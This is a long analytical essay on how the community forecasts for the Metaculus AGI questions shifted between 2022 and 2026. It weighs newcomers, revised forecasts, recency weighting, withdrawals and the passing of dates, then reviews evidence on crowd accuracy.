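The median date kept moving earlier after April. On 12 May 2022, DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, presented Gato, a single model that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. By 19 June, the median had reached January 2029.

At least one person who had already forecast on the question revised his forecast. In the comments on Jotto999's post, David Johnston wrote that he had been at 2034 when the community was at 2042, and that he had moved to 2026 because of Gato. His doubt had been more about the question's criteria than about AI in general. He had thought nobody might bother to combine language tasks and game playing in a single system until long after it became feasible, but Gato combined them. He also said he tended to defer somewhat to the community, so part of his view may have come from other forecasters' moves.

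Johnston described no change of mind in April. His forecast of 2034 was already earlier than the new community date of 2036, and the aggregate could have moved most of the way towards his forecast without him changing it.

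## After ChatGPT: the growth of the pool from late 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months AI had a mass audience. On the weak question, the number of forecasters rose from 354 in April 2022 to 1,554 around the end of 2024, while the forecast date fell from 2036 to 2026. Most of that drop came before ChatGPT's release, and most of the question's newcomers arrived after the drop was over. The dated readings therefore only partly support the idea that the date fell because ChatGPT brought in hundreds of people who expect AGI soon.

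### Counts and dates

The readings come from stored copies of the question pages and from people who wrote the numbers down at the time. Three date from the weeks around ChatGPT's release. On 11 October 2022, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, recorded 314 forecasters and a median of 2039 for the strong question. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives both questions' medians for 31 October. *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) gives the weak question's forecast date as it stood on 9 December, nine days after the release.

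The most useful source for 2023 is undated. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports both medians, a count of 747 on the weak question, and where both dates had stood "about a year ago". It mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the Lifeboat Foundation reposted it on 18 July, so the figures date from between then. They are most likely from April, because the article's year-earlier date for the weak question, October 2042, matches where that question stood at the start of April 2022, just before the big drop.

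*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives the strong question's median as of May 2024, and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives it as of December. The stored copy of Anthony's weak question that shows 1,554 forecasters dates from December 2024 or January 2025, but its contents may be somewhat older.

The weak question:

| When | Forecasters | Median |
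|---|---|---|
| Start of April 2022 | | 2042 or 2043 |
| 12 April 2022 | 354 | 2036 |
| 3 July 2022 | | March 2029 |
| 31 October 2022 | | 2028 |
| 9 December 2022 | | October 2027 |
| 24 March 2023 | | about mid-2025 |
| Probably April 2023 | 747 | January 2026 |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 1,554 | December 2026 |

The strong question:

| When | Forecasters | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probably early April 2022 | | mid-2057 |
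| 20 April 2022 | | 2045 |
| 11 October 2022 | 314 | 2039 |
| 31 October 2022 | | 2040 |
| 24 March 2023 | | about 2033 |
| Probably April 2023 | | October 2031 |
| May 2024 | | 2032 |
| December 2024 | 1,437 | 2031 |

The readings for 24 March 2023 are approximate because Leong wrote only that weak AGI was "a little over two years" away and AGI about ten.

The counts show growth but no obvious burst. If The Decoder's figure is from April 2023, about 33 people a month joined the weak question in the year before that date, and about 40 a month in the 20 months after. The strong question gained about 43 people a month between October 2022 and December 2024. The readings are too far apart to rule out a rush in December 2022.

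### Most of the fall came first

Between April 2022 and April 2023, the weak question's date moved nearly 17 years earlier, from October 2042 to January 2026. It had reached 2028 by 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Newcomers who joined after ChatGPT could therefore account for only about two years of the shift, or three if it is measured to the low point in March 2023.

Newcomers could account for more of the move on the strong question. Its forecast date moved by nearly 26 years over the same period, from mid-2057 to October 2031. About 17 years of that shift came before November 2022, and eight or nine came after.

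Counting in calendar years makes the later move on the weak question look smaller than it was, because a date less than six years away can't move nine years closer. Between the end of October 2022 and April 2023, the expected wait roughly halved on both questions, from a little under six years to a little under three for weak AGI and from about 18 years to about eight and a half for strong AGI. In the months around ChatGPT and GPT-4, forecasters changed their minds, the pool of forecasters changed, or both.

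The blogger who checked the weak question on 9 December concluded in *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* that if ChatGPT had moved the date, it was "not by much". Since Hadshar's figure could mean any month of 2028, the date had moved between two and fourteen months earlier in just under six weeks, and some of that shift may have come before the release.

After the spring of 2023, the forecast dates almost stopped getting earlier. The weak question gained another 807 forecasters by the end of 2024, more than doubling its pool, and its median moved later by 11 months. The strong question's median stayed at 2031 or 2032. The medians therefore moved least in the period when the most forecasters joined. The newcomers may have held much the same views as the existing forecasters, or copied the median they saw displayed. They may instead have expected AGI sooner, while returning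 forecasters moved their own dates later. The published medians would look the same in each case.

People who fitted trends to the strong question missed this flattening. In the discussion under Leong's 2023 post, one commenter fitted a straight line to the whole history, which had the date falling by 5.5 years per calendar year and reaching the present in October 2025. Another fitted a line only to readings from 2022 onwards, which fell by 16 years per year and reached the present on 31 October 2023. A third saw no steady trend, only one very steep update in early 2022 and little change since. The readings in the table suggest that the date fell in two large steps, by about 12 years in April 2022 and about 13 more over the following year. The size of the first step depends on The Decoder's year-old figure and a single forum comment.

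### Where the newcomers came from

Newcomers who found the AGI question through an AI forum probably have different views from those who signed up to win a prize for predicting elections. Metaculus doesn't appear to have published sign-up figures by source, or even by month, for these years, so the sources can only be compared roughly.

Forum posts and press reports were the most direct route to the AGI questions. Leong's post of March 2023 linked to both questions and suggested that the falling dates might be the long-awaited fire alarm for AGI. The Decoder told its readers that anyone could take part. Both presented an early date as the news, which could reinforce the forecast if the people they attracted were those who found the date convincing. They could also attract doubters. A forum user called titotal first responded to Leong's post by predicting no AGI within ten years.

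ChatGPT must also have brought people in directly, without an article prompting them. One commenter on Leong's post rejected the complaint that forecasters should have seen GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 coming. The commenter argued that before the public could try these models, the hype about them sounded just like the earlier hype about IBM's Watson, which came to little. Someone who thinks this way could have changed an old forecast after trying ChatGPT, or made a first one.

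Metaculus was also promoting itself. *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*, a letter by its chief executive, Dempsey, lists 13 new tournaments with $77,500 in prizes and appearances in outlets including the BBC, the Financial Times and the Washington Post. A partner had embedded Metaculus forecasts in more than 800 news articles. Most of this work concerned Ukraine, public health and nuclear risk, so it would have recruited people with wider interests than AI. The letter reports a million predictions on the site but does not give the number of users.

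Prediction contests were larger but probably mattered less than their size suggests. About 3,300 people entered the contest that the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) ran in January 2023, according to *Who Predicted 2023?*. Metaculus hosted the next one (*Metaculus Hosts ACX 2024 Prediction Contest*), so from January 2024 entrants forecast on the site itself. In early 2025 Metaculus counted over 3,000 entrants to that year's ACX contest, double the number for 2024, which implies roughly 1,500 in 2024. It also counted over 17,000 for a contest with the investment firm Bridgewater, more than ten times the year before, which implies at most 1,700 in 2024.

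Few contest entrants seem to go on to the AGI questions. The strong question gained 304 forecasters between December 2024 and August 2025. Even if all of them had come from the Bridgewater contest, they would be under 2% of its entrants. At that rate, the two contests of 2024 would have supplied about 60 people, while the strong question was gaining about 500 forecasters a year. Readers of Astral Codex Ten are probably more interested in AI than Bridgewater's entrants, so 60 may be too low, but most of the newcomers must have come some other way.

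A survey of users could show how they found the site. *ChristianWilliams's Shortform* invited people to take Metaculus's first user survey in nearly three years, apparently the one behind *Sharing Metaculus Community Survey Results* (christian, 2023), a notice dated 27 April 2023. One survey of the whole site would not settle much here, because it would describe the users of early 2023 and would need a further breakdown to separate old from new forecasters on the AGI questions. The invitation also went out on a forum for AI alignment research, whose readers are not typical.

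### How early the newcomers would have to be

We can use the readings to test the claim that newcomers caused the whole fall after October 2022. The strong question is best for this because Epoch AI recorded several points on the aggregate curve. On 11 October 2022, the crowd gave AGI a 29% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2039, 63% by 2050 and 83% by 2100.

By about April 2023 the median was October 2031, so the aggregate gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving before then. The crowd's forecast from the previous October had given about 33% for the same date, estimated by drawing a straight line between its 2030 and 2039 points. The probability therefore rose by about 17 percentage points.

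Suppose that none of the earlier forecasters changed their minds, and that those who still had weight in April were typical of the October crowd. If newcomers held a share e of the weight, the decomposition requires them to give AGI before October 2031 a probability of

33% + 17% / e.

Since this can't exceed 100%, newcomers needed at least a quarter of the weight.

Turning the probability into a date requires an assumption about the shape of the newcomers' curve. A simple one is that it matched the earlier forecasters' curve, but with every wait, counted from April 2023, shortened in the same proportion. If newcomers held half the weight, they had to give a 67% probability to AGI before October 2031, eight and a half years ahead. The earlier forecasters' curve reached 67% only around 2060, 37 years ahead. The newcomers' waits therefore had to be 23% as long, which cuts the median wait from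 16 years to less than four.

| Newcomers' share of the weight | Chance of AGI before October 2031 they had to give | Their median date | Years earlier than the earlier forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | October 2031 | 8 |
| 75% | 56% | late 2029 | 10 |
| 50% | 67% | January 2027 | 12 or 13 |
| 33% | 84% | autumn 2024 | 15 |
| 25% | over 100%, so impossible | | |

The lower rows are hard to believe. A median of January 2027 on the strong question would have been only a year after the whole crowd's date on the weak one, even though the strong question also requires the system to assemble a model car. A median of late 2029 is quite believable for people whom ChatGPT had just impressed. So if newcomers alone moved the forecast, they probably held about three quarters of the weight or more.

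Even a fairly small number of newcomers could have shifted the forecast on their own, because Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts. If only 100 newcomers had joined the 314 earlier forecasters, and all of them had forecast last, they would have held 94% of the weight. If 100 of the earlier forecasters had also returned during the same months, evenly mixed with the newcomers, the newcomers' share would have been about half. Newcomers alone can explain the shift only if there were roughly three of them for every returning forecaster.

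Explaining the shift by newcomers alone also requires that returning forecasters entered the same curve as before, even after ChatGPT and GPT-4. This is the explanation's weakest assumption, because forecasters whose views have changed are the most likely to return. If the returning forecasters had moved from 33% to 42%, newcomers with half the weight would have needed to give only 58% instead of 67%. The most likely explanation is a mixture of revised forecasts and new forecasters, though the public figures don't give the proportions.

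The same calculation can be extended to February 2025, when Metaculus's page for the strong question showed 1,499 forecasters, a median of April 2030 and an upper quartile of April 2038. The probability of AGI before mid-2039 had risen from 50% in October 2022 to about 77%. To cause that 27-point rise alone, newcomers needed at least 54% of the weight. They now numbered 1,185, compared with 314 earlier forecasters. If all forecasters were equally likely to have forecast recently, newcomers held 79% of the weight and had to put the chance at 84% while earlier forecasters stayed at 50%. That disagreement is wide but not absurd, so turnover is easier to believe as an explanation over longer periods.

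### A biased level and a biased trend

80,000 Hours thinks that Metaculus suffers from selection effects, since its forecasts seem to come from people who are unusually interested in AI. This is primarily a reason to distrust the forecast AGI date itself, though readers often take it as a reason to distrust the fall in that date.

Let P be the probability that some reference group, such as all experienced forecasters, would give AGI by 2035, and let b be the number of points by which the Metaculus aggregate exceeds it. The change in the aggregate between two dates is then

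(P1 + b1) − (P0 + b0) = (P1 − P0) + (b1 − b0).

If the selection effect b is constant, it cancels out when we measure the change in the forecast. For example, if the reference group goes from 20% to 30% and the Metaculus aggregate is always 15 points higher, the aggregate goes from 35% to 45%. Both levels are too high, but the rise of 10 points is right.

Now suppose ChatGPT attracts enthusiasts and the gap widens to 25 points. The aggregate rises from 35% to 55%, and half of the rise comes from selection. The gap could also have narrowed, because in 2020 and 2021 people needed some interest in AI to come across these questions, whereas by 2023 anyone who read the news might. If the gap had ended at only 5 points, the aggregate would have stayed at 35% despite a real change of opinion. We can't tell from the mix of forums, newspapers and contests which way the gap went.

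Whether a bias is constant also depends on the scale. If Metaculus forecasters always expect AGI in half the time that others do, then when the others go from 40 years to 20, Metaculus goes from 20 to 10. The proportional change is the same, but the fall in years is half as large. The trend can also be biased without anyone joining or leaving, if enthusiasts react more strongly to a new model than other forecasters would.

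Before ChatGPT's release, over 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, answered a question on advanced AI in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Their median was 2060. According to Hadshar, the question's criteria are harder to meet than those of Metaculus's weak question and easier than those of its strong one. When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, those two questions stood at 2028 and 2040. So Metaculus forecasters expected even the harder system 20 years before the superforecasters expected an easier one. Some of the tournament's participants argued at the time that Metaculus forecasters were too optimistic about AI.

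The newcomers of 2023 can't have created the gap between Metaculus and the superforecasters, because it was already large before they arrived. The gap doesn't show that Metaculus was wrong, since 80,000 Hours notes that events have already falsified some of the superforecasters' predictions about computing power. Finding out whether the gap grew afterwards would require a second forecast from the same superforecasters.

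Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that surveys of AI researchers and models based on computing power had also moved towards earlier dates. The forecasting team Samotsvety moved the same way. A change in who uses Metaculus could not have caused any of those moves, so it probably does not explain the whole fall on Metaculus. But Sarma and colleagues go too far in calling these methods independent, because forecasters on Metaculus can read the surveys and the models. The agreement is also only in direction, and would look much the same whether newcomers had added five years to the fall on the strong question or none.

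## Early forecasters who fell silent, and the later dates of 2025 and 2026

The median on the strong question moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 by the end of October. The weak question's date also moved back in 2025, though by less. After years in which the dates mostly moved earlier, this looked like forecasters losing confidence in fast progress, but a date can also move because people leave the pool.

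When people blame departing forecasters, they usually mean the early ones, who gave their dates in 2020 or 2021 and never came back. On the strong question, most early forecasts gave late dates, so losing them should have made the overall date earlier. That makes their departure an odd explanation for the later dates of 2025 and 2026, and their forecasts had lost their influence long before then.

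### Three ways to leave

A forecaster can fall silent and let the forecast age, or withdraw it, or leave Metaculus to withdraw it automatically.

Manual withdrawal is fairly new. Metaculus (2025) included it in a summary of changes since mid-2024, as an option for people who no longer want to be responsible for keeping a forecast current. So it probably played no part in the drop of April 2022 or the falls around ChatGPT's release.

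The scoring system gives people a reason to withdraw, because a forecast earns or loses points each day it stands. In the help pages' example with Alex, Bailey and Cedar, Bailey's withdrawal lowers the aggregate from 60% to 50% without anyone revising a forecast. The event then happens, so Bailey, who had forecast 60%, keeps the 15 points earned over three days and scores nothing for the last two. Cedar stays at 20% and loses 17 points a day. Withdrawing doesn't change earlier aggregates, so the second day's remains 60%, and an analyst who downloads the history later will still see Bailey's influence on it.

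That ten-point drop would be smaller on a date question, because Metaculus averages the curves on those questions. The example uses the median of the three forecasts, which was Bailey's. If the three percentages were chances of AGI before some date, and Bailey had forecast just after Alex, the recency-weighted average would fall from 46% to 44% after the withdrawal.

Metaculus uses automatic withdrawal to remove stale forecasts, and emails forecasters a reminder before it takes effect. By default, forecasts expire after 10% of a question's lifetime, which is about five weeks for a question open for a year. A forecast made on the opening day would stand until July 2038 on the strong question and until January 2038 on the weak question.

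Forecasters can change the percentage in their account settings. A forecast from August 2020 would have dropped off the strong question by August 2025 only if the forecaster had chosen a setting of 2.8% or less. On a one-year question, that setting would mean renewing every ten days, which few people would want. The help pages mention no maximum period and no exception for very long questions, and they don't explain how the rule treats forecasts made before it existed.

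On 18 June 2025, Metaculus announced "Important Updates to Prediction Auto-withdrawal". The announcement drew 70 comments, more than any other item on its news page between February and October that year. The strong question's date moved more than two years later between February and August, around the time of the announcement. Under the 10% rule, which the help pages still gave in November 2026, hardly any forecast on either AGI question could have lapsed by then, so auto-withdrawal probably explains little of the move. The announcement may have had more effect by reminding people of their old forecasts.

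### How little the silent forecasters weighed

The strong question had 314 forecasters in October 2022 and 1,741 in August 2025. Suppose none of the 314 updated their forecasts after October 2022, and everyone's forecast still counted. With weights of e^√n, the 314 together would have had about one part in 65 billion of the total weight, so the published date would have been the same whatever they had forecast.

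Even in February 2025, with 1,499 forecasters, the same 314 would have had about one part in three billion of the total influence. They therefore had practically no influence left to lose when the forecast date started to move later.

On the strong question, a forecaster who stopped updating in February 2025 had almost no influence on the date by August. At least 242 people joined the question between 22 February and 9 August, or 1.4 a day. About 56 new forecasts halve an old one's weight, so a forecast lost half its weight in about 40 days, or sooner if existing forecasters were also updating. If none of the 1,499 people behind the February date had updated their forecasts by August, their combined weight would have fallen from 100% to 5%.

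This also makes it hard to attribute a months-long move to manual withdrawals, because withdrawing a forecast mostly speeds up the loss of weight that happens anyway when a forecaster stops updating. A forecast that was among the newest in February and was withdrawn in March would have had a twentieth of the newest forecast's weight by August even if it had been left in place.

Removing many old forecasts at once could still move the date indirectly, because renumbering the remaining forecasts shifts weight toward the newest ones. If Metaculus removed the oldest 1,241 of the 1,741 forecasts, the newest 56 people's share of the weight would rise from 50% to 74%. Suppose those 56 gave AGI before April 2030 a 30% chance and everyone else gave it 50%. The aggregate would fall from 40% to 35%, even though the removed forecasts had almost no weight.

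Nothing suggests that this happened in 2025, and the 18-year limit makes it unlikely.

Silent forecasters can also return by reaffirming their old predictions. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button in the question feed that lets them do so without reopening the question. On a date question, the reaffirmed curve may include dates that have already passed, and those dates matter a good deal for the moves of 2025.

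### The path of both dates

On 22 February 2025, Metaculus displayed the April 2030 median for the strong question, with a lower quartile of October 2026. The August figures also come from Metaculus. The October figures come from the weak question's page, which also displayed the strong question. The March 2026 figures come from two copies kept by Longterm Wiki.

| Strong question | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the probability | Wait until the median |
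|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 1,499 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 5.1 years |
| 9 August 2025 | 1,741 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | 6.9 years |
| 30 October 2025 | about 1,800 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | 7.6 years |
| 15 March 2026 | about 1,800 | September 2032 | | 6.5 years |
| 20 March 2026 | about 1,800 | August 2032 | | 6.4 years |

For the weak question, the readings from December 2024 to October 2025 come from stored copies of Anthony's page, and the March 2026 reading comes from Longterm Wiki.

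| Weak question | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the probability | Wait until the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | 1,554 | 11 December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 | 2.0 years |
| 18 July 2025 | 1,663 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 1.8 years |
| 30 October 2025 | about 1,700 | 17 October 2027 | | 2.0 years |
| 20 March 2026 | about 1,700 | 11 April 2028 | | 2.1 years |

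The forecast wait on the strong question grew by half in eight months and then shrank again, but the median on the weak question moved 16 months later in 15 months, so the forecast arrival of weakly general AI stayed about two years away throughout.

### Crossing off the dates that passed

A forecast date can move later because time passes and AGI hasn't arrived. Someone who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2025 has to move that 10% to later dates once the year ends without it. If they spread it in proportion to the probability they had already given those dates, they have accounted for AGI not arriving in 2025 and otherwise kept their view.

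Let F be the old curve and s today's date. With everything before s crossed off, the new median m is the date for which

F(m) = (1 + F(s)) / 2.

If 16% of the old curve has passed, for example, the new median is where the old curve reached 58%.

For the strong question, we can start from the February 2025 curve and assume that its first 25% was spread evenly between then and October 2026. On that assumption, 7% of the curve had passed by 9 August 2025, about 10% by the end of October, and about 16% by mid-March 2026. The public quartiles don't fix the curve's exact shape beyond the median, so each result is a range that assumes only that the curve's density was falling from the lower quartile onwards. The same method works for the weak question, starting from December 2024.

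| | Median after only crossing off past dates | Published median |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, August 2025 | October 2030 to May 2031 | July 2032 |
| Strong, October 2025 | December 2030 to December 2031 | June 2033 |
| Strong, March 2026 | May 2031 to November 2032 | August or September 2032 |
| Weak, July 2025 | June 2027 to January 2028 | May 2027 |
| Weak, October 2025 | August 2027 to July 2028 | October 2027 |
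| Weak, March 2026 | October 2027 to December 2028 | April 2028 |

On the weak question, this is enough to account for the whole move. Someone who gives weakly general AI a 29% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it will always have a median two years away, a lower quartile ten months away and an upper quartile four years away. The crowd's quartiles in December 2024 were similar, at nearly nine months and almost five years away. A pool of such forecasters would have moved the published date from December 2026 to the spring of 2028 without changing their views on AI.

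Some forecasters may still have changed their minds, some to earlier dates and others to later ones, and newcomers could have had up to 75% of the weight by July 2025. But the later date gave readers no grounds to infer a loss of confidence.

On the strong question, by contrast, the published median in both August and October 2025 was at least a year later than crossing off past dates could explain. The crowd's probability of AGI before April 2030 fell from 50% in February to about 33% at the end of October. Past dates account for only six of those 17 points, so the other eleven must have another cause.

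Metaculus does not automatically remove probability from dates that have passed. A forecast that gave 2025 a large share keeps affecting the aggregate until the forecaster replaces it or newer forecasts outweigh it. The passing of dates therefore moves the aggregate partly through stayers who update their forecasts and partly through newcomers, who have no reason to put probability on the past. In the decomposition, the first would count as revision and the second as entry, even if everyone involved agreed about AI.

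The aggregate probably still includes some probability on past dates. In July 2025, the lower quartile on Anthony's question was 28 December, 163 days away, while the next quarter of the probability covered 490 days. Either the crowd thought AGI was three times as likely per day in the next five months as in the sixteen after that, or part of the first quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. The second explanation seems more likely to me. If ten percentage points were on past dates, removing them would have moved the median three to seven months later.

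### What newcomers could have done

The strong question gained 242 forecasters between February and August 2025. If they all forecast after everyone else, they had 95% of the weight in August, and they only needed to expect AGI around July 2032 to produce that month's median. If an equal number of earlier forecasters updated, evenly mixed with them, the newcomers had half the weight. The February curve gave a 57% to 66% chance of AGI before July 2032. With half the weight, the newcomers would have needed to give it a 34% to 43% chance if the returning forecasters kept their old curves. A gap of that size is large but not unusual on a question like this.

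From August to October, the displayed count of forecasters went from 1,741 to "1.8k", which could mean anything from 1,750 to 1,849. Under the recency weights, sixty newcomers in a pool of 1,800 could have had 52% of the total weight. The median moved from July 2032 to June 2033, so the aggregate chance of AGI before June 2033 must have fallen by 2.4 to 5 percentage points.

| Newcomers, August to October 2025 | Most weight they could have had | How far below the others they had to be |
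|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 23 to 48 points |
| 60 | 52% | 5 to 10 points |
| 108 | 73% | 3 to 7 points |

With 60 newcomers, a difference of 5 to 10 points would have been enough. Two groups of forecasters can easily differ by that much by chance. If 60 earlier forecasters had updated in the same weeks without changing their curves, the newcomers' weight would have been about 38%, and the difference needed would have been 6 to 13 points.

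Newcomers may partly explain the low starting point in February. The median had been 2031 in December 2024. In early February, Metaculus reported record numbers of new forecasters, as the Bridgewater contest opened and thousands of people joined from Brazil. Only 62 people joined the strong question between the December and February readings, but they could have had up to 56% of the weight on 22 February. If they expected AGI unusually soon and never came back, they would have pulled the date down to April 2030, and part of the later rise to July 2032 would have come from their forecasts losing weight as newer ones arrived. But the contest was not about AI, and its entrants may not have favored early dates.

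### Signs of revision

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the strong question's median moved nine or ten months earlier. Ruling out dates as they pass can't explain this, because it only moves a median later. Newcomers could have caused the move, since the rounded count leaves room for up to 99 of them. The median could also have moved earlier if the people who had pushed the date to 2033 in the autumn did not return. But some forecasters did revise in those months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their dates for automated coding forward by about a year and a half. This makes revision on Metaculus more plausible but doesn't measure it.

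The forecast date for the weak question moved the other way over the same months, from October 2027 to April 2028. If the same people had simply become more optimistic about AI, both dates should have come closer. The passing of time probably explains much of the difference. Five months are a large part of a two-year wait but a small part of a seven-year one, so a forecaster could become somewhat more optimistic and still move the weak date later. Doubts about whether anyone will put one system through all the weak question's tests could also push that date back.

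Metaculus added a "Changed my mind" button, which provides more direct evidence of changed minds than the forecast dates do. Readers can use it to update a forecast after a persuasive comment, and Metaculus uses these votes to rank the best comments of the week. The votes on the two AGI questions would identify some genuine revisions, but not those prompted by a new model or by something forecasters read elsewhere.

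The "key factors" on the question pages are less helpful, because it is hard to tell from them what moved the forecasters. Users propose these factors as reasons for AGI to come earlier or later, and others vote on them. In the March 2026 copy of the strong question's page, a war over Taiwan, strong American regulation and a collapse in funding are all labelled "Earlier". On Anthony's question in October 2025, one of the most popular factors was an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

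Comparing the forecasts of people who answered both questions would be a better test. If they moved their forecasts on the strong question earlier between October and March, but on the weak question only ruled out dates that had already passed, then people changing their minds could explain why the two questions moved in opposite directions. If their forecasts on the strong question hardly changed, the earlier date came from other forecasters. The same comparison would be worth making for the end of 2026, since Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their own forecasts earlier again that November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

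## Whether newcomers distort the aggregate or improve it

Newcomers who move a forecast date may move it closer to the truth. Nobody can check this on the AGI questions yet because they haven't resolved, but several analyses have scored Metaculus forecasts on questions that have. Most use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

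### Leaving out one person at a time

The most direct test is *Analysing Individual Contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction* (nikos, 2023), an exploratory analysis by a Metaculus employee. For each user on each yes-or-no question, nikos deleted all of that user's forecasts, recomputed the Community Prediction, and compared its Brier score, averaged over the life of the question, with that of the actual Community Prediction. The analysis excluded questions with fewer than five forecasters and those where the crowd's average forecast was below 5% or above 95%.

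In about 90% of cases, one forecaster changed the score by less than 2%. Contributions got smaller as the crowd grew, but even with more than 100 forecasters, one person could sometimes change the score by 5 to 10%.

The average contribution improved the Community Prediction, while the average user made it slightly worse. Both can be true because some people forecast far more often than others. For example, if one regular improves 200 questions by 0.001 each and ten occasional users each worsen two questions by 0.002 each, the average contribution is an improvement of 0.0007, but the average user worsens the prediction by 0.0017 per question. In the real data, people who had forecast on at least 100 questions improved the prediction on average.

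This is a mild warning about an influx of people new to forecasting. But someone new to an AGI question may not be new to Metaculus, and the forecaster counts don't separate the two groups.

### From one person to a whole cohort

An analyst could recompute the aggregate without a whole cohort, such as everyone who first forecast on a question in 2023, and score both versions once the question resolves.

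Adding up the individual contributions would not give the same answer. When one newcomer is missing, others with similar views still hold the aggregate in place. The entry term from the decomposition, e(E − S), gives the effect of removing all the newcomers, where e is their share of the weight, E their average probability and S everyone else's. Removing a single newcomer with a small weight a lowers it by about a(1 − e)(E − S), because the other newcomers remain. Summed over all of them, that comes to

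e(1 − e)(E − S),

which is too small by a factor of 1 − e. If newcomers hold half the weight and are 20 points above the others, removing them all lowers the aggregate by 10 points, but the individual effects add up to only 5. If they hold three quarters of the weight, the individual effects add up to only a quarter of the true figure. So the finding that single contributions are usually small doesn't rule out a large effect from a wave of newcomers.

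### What a bigger crowd adds

Larger crowds tend to be more accurate. Across 626 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus with horizons under a year, each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher, which narrowly includes zero. Popular questions may also be easier.

To get around that problem, *More Is Probably More* (nikos, 2023) held the question fixed and varied the crowd. It used questions with at least 150 forecasters in the first quarter of their lifetime. For each question, it drew random groups of different sizes, starting from five people, and scored the Community Prediction each group would have produced, repeating this 5,000 times per size. Accuracy kept improving as groups grew, and doubling a group from 100 to 200 people brought almost as large a percentage gain as doubling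 it from 10 to 20. Some of that gain probably came from timing, since small groups more often missed the latest forecasts. Scores also became more consistent as groups grew to about 30 people, but consistency changed little beyond that size.

But this procedure only adds people like those already in the crowd. As nikos points out, people who come because of a Twitter post may be quite different, and then the result no longer applies. The AGI questions were in this situation after ChatGPT.

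Because of the recency weights, the AGI aggregate also gains less from its size than the forecaster count suggests. A standard measure of a weighted crowd's effective size is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, which for Metaculus's weights is about 4√N, where N is the number of forecasters. The strong question's growth from 1,437 to 1,741 forecasters therefore raised its effective size only from about 152 to 167, assuming all those forecasts still stood.

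If people's probabilities for AGI by 2035 scatter randomly with a standard deviation of 25 points, that growth cuts the random error in the aggregate from 2.0 points to 1.9. If newcomers with half the weight are all 10 points too high, they add 5 points of error, and recruiting more people like them won't average it away. Metaculus' *FAQ* likewise says that biases in a crowd balance out as long as the whole group doesn't share one. On a question with this many forecasters, whether the newcomers share a bias matters much more than how many of them there are.

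### Track records

Excluding people with no record of good forecasts mostly didn't improve the Community Prediction on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, groups of the 5 to 30 forecasters with the best reputations before a question opened did worse, on average, than the full crowd. The top five also did worse than the remaining forecasters combined. Groups of 20 or more did better than the remaining forecasters, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters.

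Removing the 5 to 30 people with the lowest reputations made the Community Prediction slightly worse. New accounts started with a reputation just below zero, so the people removed may have been mainly newcomers. If so, newcomers were improving the prediction slightly, perhaps because their forecasts were recent while some of the best users had not updated theirs. This is hard to reconcile with the average user making the prediction worse, but both effects are very small.

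Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, found a clear advantage for selecting forecasters in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Their elite crowd were people who had finished in the top 2% in earlier seasons. The rival crowd was three times larger and contained the other 98% along with new, unproven forecasters. The elite was more accurate both when trading in a prediction market and when stating probabilities directly. The tournament had thousands of people and hundreds of questions from which to identify its elite, whereas on Metaculus the "best" were whichever well-regarded users had answered a question, possibly months before.

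A forecaster's track record predicts their overall accuracy across many questions better than their accuracy on a single one. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), forecasters' accuracy in one tournament season correlated at about 0.7 with their overall accuracy in the next, but only at about 0.13 with the accuracy of any one forecast. Newcomers have no record to check, but even a good record would be weak evidence of who is right on the AGI question.

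Giving more weight to forecasters with better records seems to have helped much more on AI questions than on others. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, March 2023) reported a Brier score of 0.126 for the Community Prediction across all subjects and 0.237 for AI, hardly better than always answering 50%. The Metaculus Prediction, which weighted people by past performance, scored 0.120 and 0.168. However, only about 50 AI questions had resolved by then, and the Metaculus Prediction also pushed probabilities towards 0% or 100%, which may account for part of its lead.

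More forecasters didn't seem to help on AI questions either. Across all subjects, Grilo found that questions with more forecasters had very slightly better scores, but the 33 AI questions in the same analysis showed no detectable relationship between the number of forecasters and the score. I think the AI results are the best reason in Metaculus's own record to worry about an influx of unproven forecasters, though the sample is small.

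### Overconfidence among occasional forecasters

PredictionBook, an older site for hobbyists, publishes every individual forecast. Its records cover 47,548 predictions by 1,846 people and show a large difference between occasional and regular users. In this table, overconfidence is how far a group's forecasts would have to move towards 50% to get the best possible Brier score.

| Predictions made by the user | Users | Average Brier score | Overconfidence |
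|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 615 | 0.245 | 48% |
| 2 to 4 | 545 | 0.228 | 39% |
| 5 to 10 | 258 | 0.212 | 31% |
| 11 to 25 | 182 | 0.190 | 22% |
| 26 to 100 | 170 | 0.167 | 11% |
| Over 100 | 76 | 0.153 | 6% |

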